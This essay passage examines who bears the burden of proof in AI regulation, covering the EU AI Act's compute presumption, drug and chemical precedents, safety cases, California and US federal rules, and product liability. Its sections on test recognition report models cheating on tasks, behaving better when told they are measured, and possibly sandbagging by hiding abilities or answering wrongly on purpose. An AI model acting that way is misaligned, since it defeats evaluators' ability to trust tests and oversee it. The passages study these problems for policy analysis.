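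Another objection is that careful developers will lose to careless ones. This applies mainly to voluntary burdens, since a law binds competitors too. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) finds that OpenAI's safety policy allows for competitive pressure in a way that could make the company more willing to deploy dangerous abilities. The paper takes this as support for the hypothesis that developers will race to the bottom without outside regulation. But a national law does not bind foreign developers, so the objection still largely applies without an international agreement.

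Delay also causes losses, which the formula includes in *L2*. If the loss from withholding a safe system were 11 times as large as in the example, the threshold would fall from 99% to 90%. But the loss depends on how long the delay lasts. A three-month test postpones the benefits by three months, while some of the harm from an unsafe release could be permanent. The losses from delay are therefore a strong argument for quick tests and deadlines, and against a prohibition that ends only with a scientific consensus, because nobody knows when that would come.

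Supporters of "permissionless innovation" start from Whately's point about restrictions: people may build what they like unless the state shows that it has to stop them. EU law has a related principle. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that EU measures must be suitable, necessary and balanced, so the burden of testing AI models must not clearly outweigh the benefit. Developers can still bear a burden of proof under these principles, because the state and the developer have to show different things. For example, a state has to justify requiring driving licences, but once it has, it can make each driver pass a test without proving that the driver is dangerous.

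The objection is stronger when it targets the state's own justification. A legislature needs some idea of how likely a catastrophe is, but the available estimates are largely personal judgements. Wasil and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2023 put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at about 10–25%. Nobody can check that figure against a record of similar cases. Allowing a release also relies on a judgement about the risk, and it exposes people to that risk without their agreement. A reasonable compromise is to require stronger justification for heavier restrictions, so that a duty to run tests and share the results needs much less support than a ban.

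### What happened with drugs and chemicals

Governments have placed this burden differently for other products. Under a 1938 US law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug if the Food and Drug Administration did not object in time, usually within 60 days. Congress changed the default in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Companies then had to show that a drug was both safe and effective, and wait for the agency's approval before selling it.

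The agency reviewed the drugs it had let through under the old law, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. But the economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had fallen by more than half since the change, with little improvement in their quality. Other economists disputed how much of the fall was due to the new law, because the fall had begun before 1962.

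A 1976 US law put the burden of proof on the government. The Environmental Protection Agency needed some evidence that a chemical might be harmful or widespread before it could order a company to test it. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the agency had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews, and had restricted only five existing chemicals. The European Union adopted the opposite rule, "no data, no market", in 2006, and companies had registered more than 21,000 substances by the final deadline in 2018.

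These figures suggest that companies produce far more evidence when they cannot sell a chemical without it, though registration does not show that the chemical is safe. The figures support giving AI developers the burden of production. The history of drug approval is a reason not to set the burden of persuasion too high. Drug regulators can also compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not, but no such trial can measure the risk of human extinction from AI.

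### Arguments from ignorance

Both sides sometimes treat a lack of evidence as settling the question. Yampolskiy's list of sceptical arguments includes the claim that AI is unlikely to destroy humanity because it has existed for 65 years without doing so. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a system is dangerous because nobody has shown it is safe.

A lack of evidence of danger is informative only if a real danger would probably have produced some. In the example of the regulator, suppose unsafe systems always passed the test. A pass would then leave her 89.5% sure that the system was safe, slightly less than the 90% she started with. The 65 years are weak evidence for a similar reason. A chess program from the 1960s could not have destroyed humanity however badly someone had designed it, so its harmlessness is little evidence that much more capable systems are safe. A thorough search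 that finds no danger is better evidence, and a developer who has carried one out deserves credit for it.

Even a record of success with the same machine can be misleading. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had unexpectedly eroded seals in the rockets on earlier shuttle flights. Feynman argued that surviving those flights did not guarantee surviving the next one unless engineers completely understood the problem.

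Either side can also demand an impossible proof, which lawyers call a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof. Yampolskiy wants developers to show that an AI will be safe whatever its capability, whatever it learns and however long people use it. Sceptics of AI risk may ask critics to show exactly how a system that does not yet exist would cause a catastrophe.

When a party cannot provide the proof demanded of it, courts can reverse the burden or give that party access to the other side's evidence, as when a patent holder obtains a rival's manufacturing records. Reversing the burden does not help if neither side can meet it. Access to models and training records would help whichever side bears the burden, because outside critics could look for dangers and regulators could check a developer's claims. Anyone who demands more proof should be able to name evidence that would be enough. Otherwise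 they are in effect asking for a ban, if they are a critic, or for permission to release anything, if they are a developer.

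## What developers must show, and how they try to show it

The European Union's AI Act contains a rebuttable presumption in the strict legal sense. The rule is in the European Commission's *Article 51*, part of its online edition of the Act. It concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If a developer uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train one, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities". In the notation for default rules:

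trained with over 10^25 operations : high-impact capabilities / high-impact capabilities

The basic fact is the amount of computation, which the developer can calculate. The presumed fact is that the model's abilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act classifies such a model as one with *systemic risk*. Its developer may still sell it, but has to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

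### Rebutting the EU's presumption

*Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model reaches the compute threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will reach it. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts. The basic fact can therefore be a forecast, and the notice can be due before training has finished.

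With the notice, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. Under Article 52, the Commission rejects the argument if it is poorly substantiated and the developer "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk. A developer whose evidence only balances the presumption therefore probably loses, as it would on Morgan's view, even though the guidelines give it "the burden of adducing evidence", which sounds like a burden of production alone. The guidelines also say that the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which suggests a fairly high standard. The guidelines do not bind developers, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

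As evidence of a model's capabilities, the Commission asks for benchmark results, measured or forecast, and strongly advises developers to describe the model's size, design, data and training methods. Safeguards do not count as evidence, because they reduce risk without showing that the model is any less capable. A developer that has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, still has the extra duties, but it can use the same safeguards to fulfil them.

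Suppose a company uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations on an inefficient training method, and its model scores far below the leading ones on every major benchmark. Those scores are rebutting evidence, but the Commission will still consider how far the computation exceeds the threshold. The same scores would be less persuasive from a model trained with ten times as much computation. Computation remains ordinary evidence of ability after the developer has offered rebutting evidence, just as posting a letter remains evidence that it arrived.

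A developer's model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of the notice, so the level it has to stay below rises as the leading models improve. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the criteria as "qualitative and discretionary". This makes it hard for a developer near the leading group to predict whether its evidence will be enough.

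The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If it plans to reject the argument, the developer can see a draft decision and respond. If it accepts, the duties end when the developer receives the decision, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold on its own initiative, using a separate list of criteria. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

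The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the first requests to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients.

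After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission, not the developer, has to justify a recall. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

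### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

A developer that contests the EU's presumption has to argue that its model is *not* able to do certain things. The same kind of argument appears in many *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Take the claim that a model cannot give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. The argument has three parts:

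1. Anyone able to give that help could also do certain test tasks, such as finding the errors in a laboratory procedure.
2. The model scored below a set level on those tasks.
3. The score reflects what the model can do at its best.

A critic can rebut the conclusion by getting the model to give the help. She can also undercut it, without showing that the model is dangerous, by attacking the first or third part. For example, she might show that the testers gave the model too little time or withheld tools that a real user would have.

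Refusals illustrate the problem with the third part. Suppose a model gets 100 test tasks, solves 20, fails 50 and refuses the other 30. Its score is 20%, but it might have solved some of the tasks it refused. OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which would raise the score to 50%. The company calls the result a "conservative upper bound" in a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of one of its models. If the danger level were 40%, the raw score would support the claim that the model lacks the ability, but the adjusted score would not. The adjustment works only when testers can recognise a refusal, so a model that deliberately gave wrong answers would still get a low score.

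Developers can no longer use this argument for every danger. In November 2026 OpenAI determined that its GPT-6.2 Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety policy, and rated it "High" for biological and chemical risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's statement that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. OpenAI's case on cybersecurity therefore depends on safeguards. Tests of ability still matter for deciding whether the model has also reached the Critical level in biology, which Mowshowitz doubted but not confidently.

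### When a model recognises a test

OpenAI's system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. This is potential undercutting evidence, because if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a good result may not show how it will behave in ordinary use. OpenAI had already cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

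But recognising a test does not necessarily change the result. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation and telling it an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Some models may therefore have failed because they misunderstood what the testers wanted. If so, a model's recognition of a test can be a reason to doubt an alarming result as well as a reassuring one.

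*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that found the more worrying pattern, in which a model cheats less when told it is being measured. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task measured behaviour. Adding the same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

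Anthropic has measured how often evaluation awareness affects its models' choices, but has measured less of what that effect is. In 43% of the automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a reviewer using the model's internal signals judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that estimate to know how far to discount the audits.

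Researchers can estimate how much test awareness affects a model's behaviour by suppressing the internal signals linked to it. When Anthropic did this with an earlier model, misbehaviour rose in some cases. The model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Awareness explained part of the improvement, so the original results were still evidence of better behaviour, but weaker evidence than they had seemed.

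All these findings concern how models choose to behave. To undercut a claim about what GPT-6.2 Astra is *able* to do, a critic also needs a reason to suspect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. Mowshowitz raised this worry about its biology results, some of which were slightly lower than before, but said the worry came mainly from a general concern about sandbagging.

A fair rule would require a critic who suspects sandbagging to show that models of this kind change their behaviour in similar tests, and then require the developer to measure the effect. If the bare possibility of sandbagging were enough to reject a test, no test of a capable model could count, and the developer would face a devil's proof. Requiring the critic to prove that the model was sandbagging, on the other hand, would let through any model that did it well. A developer with the burden of persuasion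 would lose if it had no answer to the critic's evidence. If critics had that burden, undercutting the developer's tests would gain them little, because they would still have to show that the model is dangerous.

### Safeguards when nobody can rule out danger

Developers' policies sometimes resolve this kind of doubt in favour of caution. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined whether the model was capable enough to require these protections. The company applied them because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

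Safeguards were therefore the default, and Anthropic needed good evidence to go without them. This makes sense when their drawbacks are much smaller than the harm they might prevent, because even a small chance of that harm then justifies them.

The weakness of such a rule is that the company both presents the evidence and judges it. The company can also rewrite the rule.

Anthropic's policy now also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, based on a doubling of the pace at which capabilities improve. The company can meet it through observed or expected progress. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic warned in an October filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had done so, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card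 for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

A company that waits for observed progress may act too late, because measurements of an accelerating process are out of date by the time anyone has them. The EU asks for early notice for a similar reason. But outsiders can check an estimate of computation much more easily than they can check a company's expectations about its own research. They would find it especially hard to challenge an expectation of no acceleration.

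### What American lawmakers have asked for

California considered a rule much like the EU's before the EU's took effect. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others of similar ability. Before training such a model, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The developer had to allow a margin for safety and for later modifications, and certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

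A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it had strong security, a way to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The determination thus exempted a developer from duties, as a successful argument under Article 52 does. The draft was stricter than Article 52 because a developer that failed to make the determination could also be barred from releasing the model.

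Legislators later dropped the determination and required developers to take reasonable care, which shifted the focus from what the model could do to how the company behaved. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on their risk assessments when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A company can be fined for failing to publish, but it meets its duty to disclose if it publishes an honest account of a serious risk, and the law does not require it to show that the risk is low.

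Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, notes that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 but later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing calls "far weaker". However, after SB 1047 was amended in 2024, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The federal government has acted without a settled rule. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*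 (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. If so, developers need a licence but have no published standard of proof to meet. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details of the arrangement, so developers cannot know what evidence would be enough.

Proposals from the autumn would make developers' duties more explicit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, which would give developers a burden of production. The government could also block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply regardless of the evidence, and would give evaluators time to collect more. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic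 will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but wants the other measures to apply to the whole industry.

Anthropic's draft with the $1 billion threshold would leave release as the default. Mills reports that a Senate bill Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

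### After someone is harmed

The rules so far apply before anyone has suffered harm, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive applies afterwards. It treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but several presumptions help them.

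A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or that it caused the damage, the claimant need only show that it is likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

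The presumption about withheld evidence most directly addresses the developer's advantage in information. A company that withholds its test records from the court risks losing on the question of defect, even if the records would not have proved a defect.

### The rules side by side

| Rule or proposal | Who must show what | What happens if nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | The developer of a model above 10^25 operations must show that it poses no systemic risk | Extra duties apply, but sales may continue |
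| EU power to restrict or recall a model | The Commission must justify the measure | The model stays available |
| Anthropic's 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic must rule out a dangerous ability, to its own satisfaction | Anthropic adds stronger safeguards |
| SB 1047, first draft (never law) | The developer must reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | Safety duties apply, and an unreasonable remaining risk blocks release |
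| SB 53, California | The developer must disclose its safety framework and risk assessments | The developer may face a fine |
| US federal arrangement since June 2026 | Developers may offer early access; the government has published no standard of proof | Release is formally allowed, but the government may intervene |
| Amodei's November 2026 proposal | Developers must assess risks and accept outside tests | The government could block training it considers risky |
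| Anthropic's draft proposal on releases | Whoever wants to block a model must show a threat of over $1 billion in damage | Release goes ahead |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The injured person must prove defect, damage and cause, with help from presumptions | The claim fails, unless a presumption applies and the company does not rebut it |
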